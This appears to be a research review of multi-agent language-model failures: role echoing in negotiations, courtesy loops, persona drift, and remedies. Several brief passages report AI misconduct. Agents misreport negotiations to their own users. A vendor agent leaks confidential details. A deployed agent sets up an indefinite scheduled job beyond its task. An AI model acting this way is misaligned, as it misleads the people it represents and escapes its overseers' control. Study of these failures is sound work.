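The judge evaluated only the 93.2% of conversations in which the agents completed their task. Shekkizhar and colleagues excluded the rest to avoid confusing an agent that lost its identity with one that could not do the task. Even if every excluded conversation contained echoing, an average rate of 33% would rise only to about 38%. The rates for individual models could change more if their failures were concentrated among the excluded runs.

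Because of this selection, every echoing conversation in the results also counts as a success by the usual measure. A hotel booking is complete once the hotel agent records it with its tool, which doesn't record who proposed the price or which party they were speaking as. In the printed examples, the seller agents accept the customer's strange message and carry on, whereas a human clerk would probably ask what was going on. A developer who tracks only completed bookings would see that a Gemini 2.5 Flash customer nearly always succeeds, but would miss that it echoes in about two-thirds of conversations.

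Researchers had recorded such slips in earlier tests but treated them as a nuisance. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, CRMArena-Pro, a test of business agents, reported that the simulated user strayed from its persona in one of 20 sampled conversations, and predicted that better models would solve the problem.

The study does not establish how much echoing harms an agent's results. Its scoring rules would allow a direct comparison of the points that customer agents earned with and without echoing, for the same model and seller, but Shekkizhar and colleagues report only that results varied widely within a single setup. Without that comparison, an echoing rate of 70% could mean that most customers got a bad deal or that most of them only ended the conversation with the kind of goodbye that service staff use.

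### Three attempts at a remedy

The simplest remedy is a clearer role prompt, and Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions. The minimal prompt states the role, and the behavioral one also tells the agent to act like someone who needs a room and wants good value. The strongest adds that the agent represents only the customer's interests and has no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of taking the other side stayed between 64% and 73% with all three. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed, and the overall improvement was modest.

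The wording makes this a less severe test than it seems. The strongest hotel prompt tells the agent whose interests to serve but doesn't forbid it to talk like hotel staff, which is what the judge mostly looks for. The shared part of the customer's prompt also contains lines that would suit a seller better. It begins "You are a customer agent", which could describe someone in customer service. It also promises a commission and includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments." The commission and the flexibility line remain in all three versions. Some of the echoing may therefore come from the prompt, but the prompt can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same lines and ended up at opposite ends of the table.

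The second remedy was to remind the agent of its identity every few turns. The software added the reminder, under a heading about reasserting identity, to the agent's own latest message in the conversation history. This disrupted the conversations, because a model tends to continue in the style of what it appears to have written before. The customer agent began adding the heading and the reminder to the messages it sent. In one case it told the hotel that "your reservation" was confirmed, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then added that it was a customer agent. The reminder also came too late to prevent the first slip. The failure is weak evidence about whether reminders work in general, because a reminder in a separate system message would not have looked like the agent's own writing.

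The third remedy worked much better: echoing fell to about 9%. Each reply had to fill in two fields, first "role", a short description of who the agent is, and then "message". Because a model writes its reply in order, it had to state its identity immediately before writing each message. The software passed only the message to the partner.

That figure does not belong next to the averages of 33% and 38%. Those include the Gemini models, which the researchers left out of this test because they could not combine tools with a fixed reply format. The study gives no average for the remaining models without the role field, so the true size of the improvement has to come from individual models:

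| Customer agent | Without the role field, average of the three sales settings | With the role field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | Below 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Between 5% and 13% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5 | Between 2% and 10% | Below 10% |

For GPT-4o, the echoing rate fell by more than two thirds. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had little room to improve, and the published figures do not show whether they did. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 must account for much of the remaining change, but the study does not give their starting averages. The remedy therefore worked for at least one model that echoed often, but its effect on the Gemini models, which echoed most, is unknown.

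A role field would also let the software compare an agent's stated role with its assigned one and ask for a new reply when they differ, though the researchers did not try this. The check would catch only agents that state the wrong role. It would miss a customer agent that writes "customer" in the first field and a hotel's welcome in the second.

### Similar counts by other groups

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) uses the same definition of echoing for conversations in which neither agent is selling anything. A "client" agent with an invented persona and a worry, such as how to save for retirement, talks to a "responder" that plays a sympathetic acquaintance. In one transcript, the client asks for help with its finances, then in its next message asks whether the responder has thought about making a budget.

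Researchers compared two ways of giving agents the conversation transcript. In one, both agents received the same labelled transcript, so the labels could be wrong for one of them. In the other, the software relabelled the transcript from each agent's point of view. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the shared transcript and in none with the relabelled one. With the shared transcript, echoing was most common when GPT-4o-mini was the client, at 57% or more with every responder.

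This apparent fix mostly corrects a mistake that Shekkizhar and colleagues did not make in *Echoing*. They gave each agent its own version of the conversation, and the agents echoed anyway. Wrong labels are evidently enough to cause echoing, but agents that bargain can echo even when the labels are correct.

The zero is also less certain than it appears. The judge model in Luo and Laban's study still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the annotators rejected every flag. With the shared transcript, they had agreed with 97% of the flags in their sample. This difference is odd. The relabelled conversations may have contained only borderline cases, or the annotators may have applied a different standard to them. The improvement is far too large for either explanation to eliminate it.

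*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to echoing in simulated customers used to test sales agents. Each model was given a real sales conversation with human participants up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. GPT-4o took the salesperson's part in 17.4% of these messages, for instance by pitching the product. Two models that other groups had trained to imitate users did so in 18.8% and 21.6%. The rate was 8.8% for a simulator that Su and colleagues trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations.

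These percentages are per message, while those in *Echoing* are per conversation, so they can't be compared directly. If a conversation had eight customer messages, each with a 17.4% chance of a slip independent of the others, 78% of conversations would contain at least one slip. Even the specially trained simulator would slip in about half of its conversations. Real slips probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

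In the test by Su and colleagues, GPT-4o slipped out of its role in about one message in six, even though the conversation up to that point came from people who had kept to theirs. The problem can therefore start without a second model. This contradicts the claim by Shekkizhar and colleagues in *Echoing* that the failure is unique to conversations between agents, where no human keeps the exchange on course. Two models may well make the problem worse by copying each other's mistakes.

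### What newer models do

By late 2026 the models in *Echoing* were at least one generation old. The closest successor, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), comes partly from the same team. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted for different people or organisations. Its list of 20 kinds of failure does not include swapping roles. Frequent swaps would probably have been on the list, since it was drawn from the transcripts and the lead author had already studied echoing. This is only indirect evidence of progress, because the study did not measure how often agents echoed.

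The agents still failed the parties they represented while staying in their roles. In a dispute over a service outage, a client's agent and a vendor's agent filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks of the outcome. The vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 on a separate check of conduct because it had told the client confidential details about the cause of the outage. In another run, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of a shortage contradicted the public shipping record. It asked about the discrepancy, accepted an evasive answer, and left without the eight tents it wanted, although the warehouse held 40. Neither the vendor's agent nor the shopping agent sounded like its opponent, so a judge that looked for borrowed phrases would have passed both.

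An agent can also be disloyal by misreporting the negotiation to its own user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents did this in 13.0% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, 11.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.5% with Claude Sonnet 5. A user who relies on such a report may accept a poor offer or give up too early, even though the agent spoke as the customer throughout the negotiation.

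Some evidence suggests that the side that loses its identity more often is not the side that concedes more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what their opponents valued but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. When only one side had been told the other's preferences, the informed side often got less in return for its concessions. Sellers were more accommodating overall, whereas in *Echoing* customers lost their identity more often. The two studies used different bargaining tasks, so the contrast needs to be tested within one experiment, but it is a reason not to treat an echoing rate as a measure of who is losing the negotiation.

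## Why do agents get stuck thanking each other?

Courtesy loops start when an agent has nothing left to do but must still take its turn, like the hotel customer that welcomed "Mr. Smith" when it had nothing left to negotiate. When the caterer thanks the cook for the last recipe, the framework still requires a reply from the cook. With no instruction to carry out, the cook says "You're welcome" and offers more help, as its chat training taught it to do when a user says thank you. The caterer answers in kind, and after a few rounds the latest messages in each agent's record are all exchanges of thanks. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, so each round makes another one more likely.

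Politeness alone would only produce a slightly long goodbye. If every message had a fixed 20% chance of ending the conversation, farewells would last five messages on average, and about one in 7,500 would go past 40. For a loop to run for hours, the chance of ending must be close to zero, either because the agents have no way to stop or because the repetition has lowered it.

Repetition can get a model stuck even without a partner or any courtesy. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text eventually alternated between two versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how models predict the next word from the words so far, which reinforces whatever is already there.

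### A team that reviewed papers

CAMEL's agents exchanged goodbyes when running on gpt-3.5-turbo. According to the documentation for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for linking agents, the same model causes a "gratitude loop", while GPT-4 has no problem remembering instructions. But D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) encountered the loop with GPT-4 in *MARG*.

MARG writes review comments on scientific papers. Its version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the software divides each paper among several worker agents. A leader agent coordinates them, and an expert agent helps with a particular kind of comment, such as criticism of the experiments. To message the others, the leader writes "SEND MESSAGE:" followed by the text. The software sends this to every other agent and returns all their replies to the leader. Once the leader writes something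 without that header, the software treats the task as complete and prompts it for the final answer.

The conversation therefore ends only when the leader stops sending messages, so a thank-you from the leader keeps it going. In D'Arcy and colleagues' example, the leader thanks everyone for their feedback and cooperation, the workers answer "You're welcome, Agent 0.", and the leader then thanks them for their responses. Because each message goes to the whole group, a single thank-you can prompt a reply from every worker.

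MARG may make this worse by shortening its agents' message histories. A worker keeps only its initial prompts and the three most recent messages, since its part of the paper takes up most of the space. The leader keeps everything it has sent but loses older replies. After a couple of rounds of thanks, a worker's recent messages would all be pleasantries, and the leader's history would be filling up with its own thank-yous. D'Arcy and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it follows from their design.

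One remedy is for the software to look for duplicate messages, because the messages in these loops usually deteriorate until they are identical. When it finds a duplicate, it inserts a "user" message that points out the repetition and tells the agent not to send that message again.

The leader also sometimes left the header off a message meant for the other agents, especially in longer conversations. Under MARG's stop rule, that would end the discussion too early. As a second correction, the software adds a short reminder of the protocol whenever the leader receives messages. Workers also have a fixed phrase for declining to reply, which gives them an alternative to "You're welcome". If the leader's message names an agent and that agent declines, the software prompts it to answer anyway.

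D'Arcy and colleagues do not report how often the loops occurred or how often these corrections worked. In their user study, the specialised version of MARG produced 3.7 good comments per paper, against 1.7 for the best baseline, but that comparison covers the whole system and does not isolate the effect of the corrections. MARG does establish that a model that is good at following instructions can still fall into a courtesy loop, at least when stopping requires it to leave a friendly message unanswered.

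### Loops between deployed agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for loops among agents that ran around the clock and had their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They became interested in loops after two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. The agents' owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux, but it later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

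The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. In one attempt, they asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the last attempt, a researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost less than a dollar at a few dollars per million tokens. The lack of an end point was a bigger danger than the cost. The agents began designing a protocol to coordinate with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

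This was not a courtesy loop, because thanks played no reported part in it and the researcher's instruction guaranteed that every message would ask for another. It still supports the first half of the mechanism, since the same two agents stopped within minutes when nobody had ordered them to keep replying. But the evidence is weak, because there was only one run of each kind and the two conversations differed in other ways.

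In a separate test, after a researcher had berated Ash for naming people in a public post, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, then answered the next person who addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no mute function. OpenClaw, the framework that ran these agents, does let an agent answer a periodic check-in with a code word when nothing needs attention, and the software then hides that reply. Ash had no equivalent for chat messages, so deciding to stop did not prevent the framework from calling it again.

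In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), two Claude agents running an office shop fell into congratulating each other. One was the shopkeeper, and the other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night. In the printed excerpt, Cash celebrates an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 and declares "eternal transcendence infinite complete". The shopkeeper repeats the phrase in capitals and adds its own "ultimate final response and conclusion". By the agents' own count, the period they were celebrating had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes.

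Both agents keep saying they are done, and each such message gives the other something to praise. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with what it calls "more aggressive prompting", but it does not give the wording or say on how many nights they occurred before and after the change.

### What happens when there was never a task

The talk of transcendence resembles a pattern that Anthropic had described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them almost no direction beyond prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic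 called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers interviewed in *Claude Finds God*, describe a regular sequence in which the models discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the conversation, and then drift into bliss. The grateful phase is the one that matters for courtesy loops, and it looks like the start of a goodbye that the setup doesn't allow the models to finish.

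Another test supports this reading. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they chose, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but the thanks could now serve as a farewell, and the copies typically stopped before the spiritual phase. The card doesn't report how many conversations this test included or whether every pair used the option.

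The bliss state also appeared in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, where about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor agent was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning hidden computer networks. Later it wrote that "the gateless gate stands open." Sam Bowman explained in a 2025 thread that the researchers had set a fixed number of turns, so an auditor that had finished its assignment had to keep talking, and the conversation would sometimes move from hostility to gratitude and then to awe.

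The 13% is still a poor estimate of how often working agents get stuck. It counts only bliss, so it misses agents that exchange ordinary thanks until the limit. It also comes from tests that forced conversations to continue, whereas many frameworks are designed to end them when the work is done.

### Small habits that add up

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a model talking to itself amplifies its own biases. If Claude has a very slight bias toward warm, spiritual talk, its answer to a question about flatworms won't show it. But when two copies talk, each picks up the other's tone and adds a little more, so after hundreds of exchanges such talk can fill the whole conversation. The same argument would apply to a bias toward expressing appreciation, which nearly every chat model has.

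Bowman thinks this is about right. His colleague Kyle Fish has two reservations. He is surprised that the same tendency dominates nearly every time, and he points out that simple amplification should have made the philosophy ever deeper, but the conversations pass through distinct phases. Their interviewer adds that a feedback loop should make the conversations increasingly manic, but they wind down to near silence. This last objection may be weaker than it sounds, because a feedback loop can also make messages shorter. An agent that receives a single emoji has little to build on and may send back another.

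Later models ended up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists how the copies' conversations ended:

| Model | Typical end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
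| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

Bliss disappears from the Claude 4.5 generation on, but the models still tend to get stuck. Claude Mythos Preview is far stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that ran CAMEL, yet it often got stuck in the same way as CAMEL's assistant, which remarked on the loop and then continued it.

### Does one model pull the other along?

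Ko and Geiping studied models from several companies in conversations with a topic but no task. Two agents debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against. The agents ran on the same model in some debates and on different models in others. The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and subtracted each topic's average. They then compared where the debates ended.

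When a model debated itself, its conversations started near those of other models and moved toward a region of their own. To test whether these regions are distinct, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endings. They take any value above one as a sign of separation. But the average distance between two groups already contains the spread of both, so for model A and its neighbour B the score works out as:

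score = (D² + W_A + W_B) / W_A

Here D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, and W_A and W_B are their spreads. The score exceeds 1 even if the centres coincide, and it equals 2 if the spreads are also equal. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so these scores are weak evidence of separate end states. Better evidence comes from the repeated runs, which returned to similar regions, and from differences in style that a judge model could identify. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model.

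The researchers also ran a control in which each model debated itself and both agents were neutral "discussants" with no side to defend. Different models' conversations still diverged, so the end states don't depend on the roles of supporter and opponent.

When two different models talked, they did not influence each other equally. Ko and Geiping measure this influence on a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ends where its partner would have. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from Nvidia, moved 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but the published pairings include only one partner for it. Chance variation in the starting measurements raises these scores, so a model with erratic endings would look easier to influence than it is.

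The result most relevant to courtesy loops is that models flattered more (praised their partner or the conversation, as scored by the judge) when they debated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated themselves. One effusive agent may therefore be enough to draw a more reserved partner into exchanging compliments. The debates can't show whether the pair would then get stuck, because they stopped at 20 turns and the models always had a topic left to argue about.

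### Loops in the program itself

An ordinary programming mistake can also make agents run endlessly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned.

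Retry loops were the largest group, with 17 cases. In one project, a planner asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the reply has the right format. The code discards the error when a reply fails and doesn't limit the number of attempts. If the model kept making the same formatting mistake, the planner would call it forever. An assistant published by Nvidia has a similar flaw. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the record and tries again.

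A retry loop needs no conversation partner and continues because each reply fails a check. In a courtesy loop, every reply is acceptable, but the conversation as a whole has no purpose. Making the planner more or less polite would make no difference. A code word for ending the conversation would not help either, because the program accepts only a valid plan and would reject the code word as another badly formatted reply.

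The two kinds of loop overlap in 14 of the confirmed cases, which are conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. Across all types of loop, 26 cases relied on a model's output to determine when to stop. Two agents that began thanking each other in such a program could continue until someone noticed the charges. But Hou and colleagues examined code without running it, so they found places where a loop could happen. They also excluded conversations that merely make no progress, since the code alone can't reveal them. Their 0.7% therefore doesn't measure how often courtesy loops occur. Many projects with a proper limit may still waste every message up to that limit.

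### Four ways to stop

| Device | What ends the loop | Does it remove the tendency? |
|---|---|---|
| Message limit | The software counts messages | No, it only cuts the conversation off |
| Duplicate detection | The software finds a repeated message and steps in | No, it interrupts a loop that has already formed |
| End token | An agent writes an agreed word | No, but it gives the agent something to write besides thanks |
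| End-conversation tool | An agent calls a function that closes the conversation | No, but it removes the obligation to reply |

A message limit is the only one of the four that works whatever the models do. In Microsoft's AutoGen guide, *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*, the programmer sets it with a single number. The limit has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task, so agents that finish a short task can still exchange pleasantries for many messages. It must also be a maximum, so that agents can stop sooner. Bowman's fixed number of turns kept the agents talking after they had finished.

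Duplicate detection reacts sooner, but a check for identical text like MARG's misses any loop that varies its wording. Claude Opus 4 could have passed such a check for a long time by adding one more spiral emoji to each message. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", a related problem in which a sales agent sends fluent, relevant messages that repeat the same approach in new words each time the other side rejects it. Catching these loops requires comparing the meaning of messages or checking whether anything outside the conversation has changed, as ChatDev's rule about unchanged code does. MARG's intervention has another weakness, because its warning is itself a message that the agent has to reply to.

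An end token such as CAMEL's code word works only if an agent writes it when another thank-you is the more natural reply. AutoGen's workaround for gpt-3.5-turbo is to repeat the instruction in the prompt as a "little nudge". Matching on text can also stop a conversation too early. Microsoft's later documentation for AutoGen includes a rule that ends a conversation when a chosen text is mentioned, so an agent that promised to write the word once the work was done could end the conversation before doing the work.

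An end-conversation tool avoids that confusion because calling a function is separate from writing a message. The best evidence for any of the fixes also comes from this tool, which the copies of Claude Opus 4 used to stop after about seven turns. They had no work to do, however, so the result doesn't show that agents with a task would use the tool at the right time. An agent might end the conversation before the shopping list is finished. The version that Anthropic later released is meant for rare cases of persistent abuse by users, so a developer who wants two agents to end a friendly conversation has to supply the tool and explain when to use it.

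## Does an assigned persona fade as a conversation grows longer?

Unlike a courtesy loop, persona drift can begin while the work is still going well. A common explanation is that the role prompt comes at the start of the conversation and loses influence as more text follows it. This is probably part of the answer, but length can't be the only cause, because personas hold steady in some long conversations.

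### Eight rounds between two copies of LLaMA 2

Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CAMEL. They gave two copies of a model different role prompts and had them talk for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. One copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to be full of joy. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the model answer with the earlier conversation in its context. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

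This design needs no human or AI judge, and the probes can't disturb the conversation because their answers never enter it. Many of the 100 role prompts are much simpler than a persona, though. Some only set the language or format of the answer, or give the model a fact to remember.

Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its role prompt less and less as each conversation went on, with a significant drop within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's role prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did better, but its adherence to its prompt still fell by 10%. Both models date from 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but researchers still cite the explanation that Li and colleagues proposed.

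### Where the attention goes

To write each token, a language model weighs all the tokens before it. It does this in many parallel units called attention heads, and in each head the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues summed the weights on the s tokens of the role prompt at the moment the model writes token t:

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + ... + αₛ

If a model spread its attention evenly, π would be s/t, so a 200-token role prompt would get 20% of the attention at token 1,000 and 5% at token 4,000. In LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next, after the partner had spoken. The published curves cover 12 conversations and a single attention head, in a much smaller model than the one used to measure drift.

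Their theoretical account explains both the level stretches and the drops. A model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the role prompt's tokens all point into one narrow cone. Attention builds new tokens by adding up earlier ones with positive weights, and such a sum stays in the cone unless the model's other operations push it out. The model's own replies therefore stay close to the role prompt. The partner's words come from outside the cone and widen it, so the role prompt's region makes up a smaller part of it.

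The proof assumes that those other operations are harmless and leaves out some of the model's layers. It also gives little indication of how fast the role prompt should lose influence. Li and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where the partner's tokens are random, the cone eventually fills the entire space. But this takes more tokens than the space has dimensions. For LLaMA2-70B, the space has 8,192 dimensions, and the model can process only 4,096 tokens at once. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some decline but doesn't explain why it would be significant within eight rounds.

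### Split-softmax and its price

If too little attention to the role prompt causes the drift, forcing the model to pay more should reduce it. Li and colleagues do this with a method called split-softmax, which raises the role prompt's share from π to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1:

for tokens in the role prompt: α′ = α × πᵏ / π

for all other tokens: α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

If the role prompt gets 9% of the attention and k is 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.09, or 30%. Every weight inside the role prompt grows by a factor of 3.3, every other weight shrinks to 77% of its old value, and the total is still 1. If the share had already fallen to 1%, the method would raise it to 10%, a tenfold increase, so the boost is proportionally larger when the role prompt gets less attention. When k is 1, the weights don't change.

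Split-softmax takes the extra attention from the rest of the conversation, and the model gets worse at other things. Li and colleagues measured this by giving the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, in the middle of a conversation. The more strongly they applied split-softmax, the more accuracy fell. The same was true of two alternatives: repeating the role prompt before the partner's messages, and classifier-free guidance, which computes the next word with and without the role prompt and exaggerates the difference.

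For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model to its role prompt at least as well as the alternatives, averaged over the conversation. But it did better only in the early rounds, and repeating the role prompt worked better later, although a remedy for fading attention should help most late in the conversation, when attention has faded most. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model from a company don't have.

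### Patients fade, students do not

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied user simulators in three parts: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner for open-ended chat. Their main measure is prompt-to-line consistency. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, compares each of the simulator's T messages with the role prompt P and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not:

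consistency = (J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + ... + J(P, r_T)) / T

A second measure, line-to-line consistency, checks each of the simulator's messages against all its earlier ones. A third uses questions about the persona, such as how comfortable a patient feels in crowds, and compares the answers implied by the conversation with those implied by the role prompt.

The table gives prompt-to-line consistency for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the researchers trained it to stay in character.

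| Simulated user | Untrained, 10 messages | Untrained, 60 messages | Trained, 10 messages | Trained, 60 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chat partner | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Without training, only the patient became less consistent in longer conversations. The student barely changed, and the chat partner became more consistent, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not explain. Because each score averages a whole conversation, it understates the patient's decline. If the first ten messages of a 60-message conversation score 0.74, as a short conversation does, the other fifty must average about 0.54.

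Larger models also struggled to play patients. On a small sample of conversations, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B scored about 0.95 or higher as students and chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues report that simulated patients tend to be "cured" within a few turns, and suspect that chat training makes models too cheerful to play someone who is depressed.

Some of the patient's decline may not be a failure. In one conversation, the patient is Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. He first dismisses "therapy-nonsense", but after several questions he admits he is afraid of "getting exposed". The judge marks this as inconsistent, although a real person like Henry might well open up to a good therapist. The judge also makes clear mistakes. It faulted a patient with imposter syndrome for fearing that one wrong move would bring everything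 crashing down, even though that fear is close to a description of the condition.

For two of the models, line-to-line consistency rose as conversations grew longer, while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The rise is surprising because a longer conversation gives each new message more earlier ones to contradict. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that messages that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another, so a drifting agent may settle into a different character.

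*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that drift also depended on the topic. Models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy but stayed stable in those about code.

### Does the drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation continues. They had small open models play shoppers and airline passengers, and compared each model's next-word predictions with those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. The difference stayed within a narrow band from the early turns to the late ones.

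In a second task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while new requests pulled against those rules. Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force brings the model back whenever it strays. To test this, they fitted a line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

A negative b means that large divergences tend to shrink, but this can happen without any force acting on D. If D varies at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, and b comes out at −1. Without reminders, the fitted values for GPT-4.1 (−0.96) and Llama 3.1 70B (−1.05) were close to what random variation would produce, while the value for Llama 3.1 8B was −1.43.

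The flat trend is better evidence than the force, but it shows only that the gap between two models did not grow. If GPT-4.1 drifted the same way as the model under test, the gap would stay level while both moved away from the goal. Eight turns is also short, and a study of newer models found personas still fading after 28 messages.

### Larger models and hotter arguments

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* reports that larger models drift more from their personas. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as regrets and friendship, and the researchers gave them psychological questionnaires after themes 12, 24 and 36. Of 40 traits, 23 showed no significant change in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 in the 70B version, 7 in the 405B version and 5 in GPT-4o.

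These agents had no assigned persona, so the result concerns the character a model shows by default. The small models often refused to discuss a theme because they were AIs, or explained it in general terms, so they had little personal history to contradict. The large models invented memories and feelings, which became part of the conversation and shaped their later answers. The count also treats any change too small or too noisy to be statistically significant as stability, so a model that answers erratically can look stable.

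Assigning a persona helped Llama 3.1 405B keep more traits but did little for GPT-4o. Llama kept 10 or 16 traits, depending on the type of persona, compared with 7 without one. GPT-4o kept 2 or 6, compared with 5 without one.

In one study, agents confused their assigned nationality less often when told to debate than when told to collaborate. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo agents different nationalities and had groups of five discuss questions about international politics. In groups told to collaborate, an agent claimed the wrong nationality about once in 200 messages. In one transcript, the Spanish agent begins a message with "As the French agent". In groups told to debate and defend their views, this happened once in 2,000 messages or once in about 5,500 (the paper gives both figures). These results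 suggest the opposite of the paper's abstract, which says that debate makes agents less constant.

The slips usually followed a mention of another nationality in the previous message, so they look more like sudden confusion than gradual fading. Opinions were much less stable than nationalities, so an agent can keep saying it is Spanish after giving up the view it was meant to represent. After a debate, 46% of agents that had started as the only dissenter gave a different answer in private, compared with 15% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start.

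### Training a model to stay in character

The scores for trained models in the table come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded each message for its consistency with the role prompt, as scored by the judge. Averaged over all conversation lengths, consistency rose from 0.66 to 0.90 for patients, from 0.82 to 0.99 for students, and from 0.62 to 0.98 for chat partners.

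They report in their abstract that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%, which understates the reduction. The figure appears to be the 58.5% relative gain in the chat partner's score. Inconsistency, meaning the share of messages the judge rejected, fell by 72% for patients, 97% for students and 95% for chat partners. The trained patient's persona still faded as the conversation grew longer, but about half as much as the untrained patient's.

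Fine-tuning the model to imitate example conversations was simpler and less reliable than reinforcement learning. It worked as well for open chat, but it did not improve the simulated students, and it lowered the simulated patients' score to 0.56.

Unlike split-softmax, the training barely reduced general ability. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons, compared with 22.9% for the original, after a correction for answer length. But the same judge gave the rewards and scored the final conversations, so the model may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Human ratings supported the improvement, although the paper gives no separate figure for them. A second judge gave the trained patients low marks for adapting to the conversation (40%) and for being informative (35%). A therapist in training might learn little from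 a patient who is consistent but never changes.

### When to remind, and what to say

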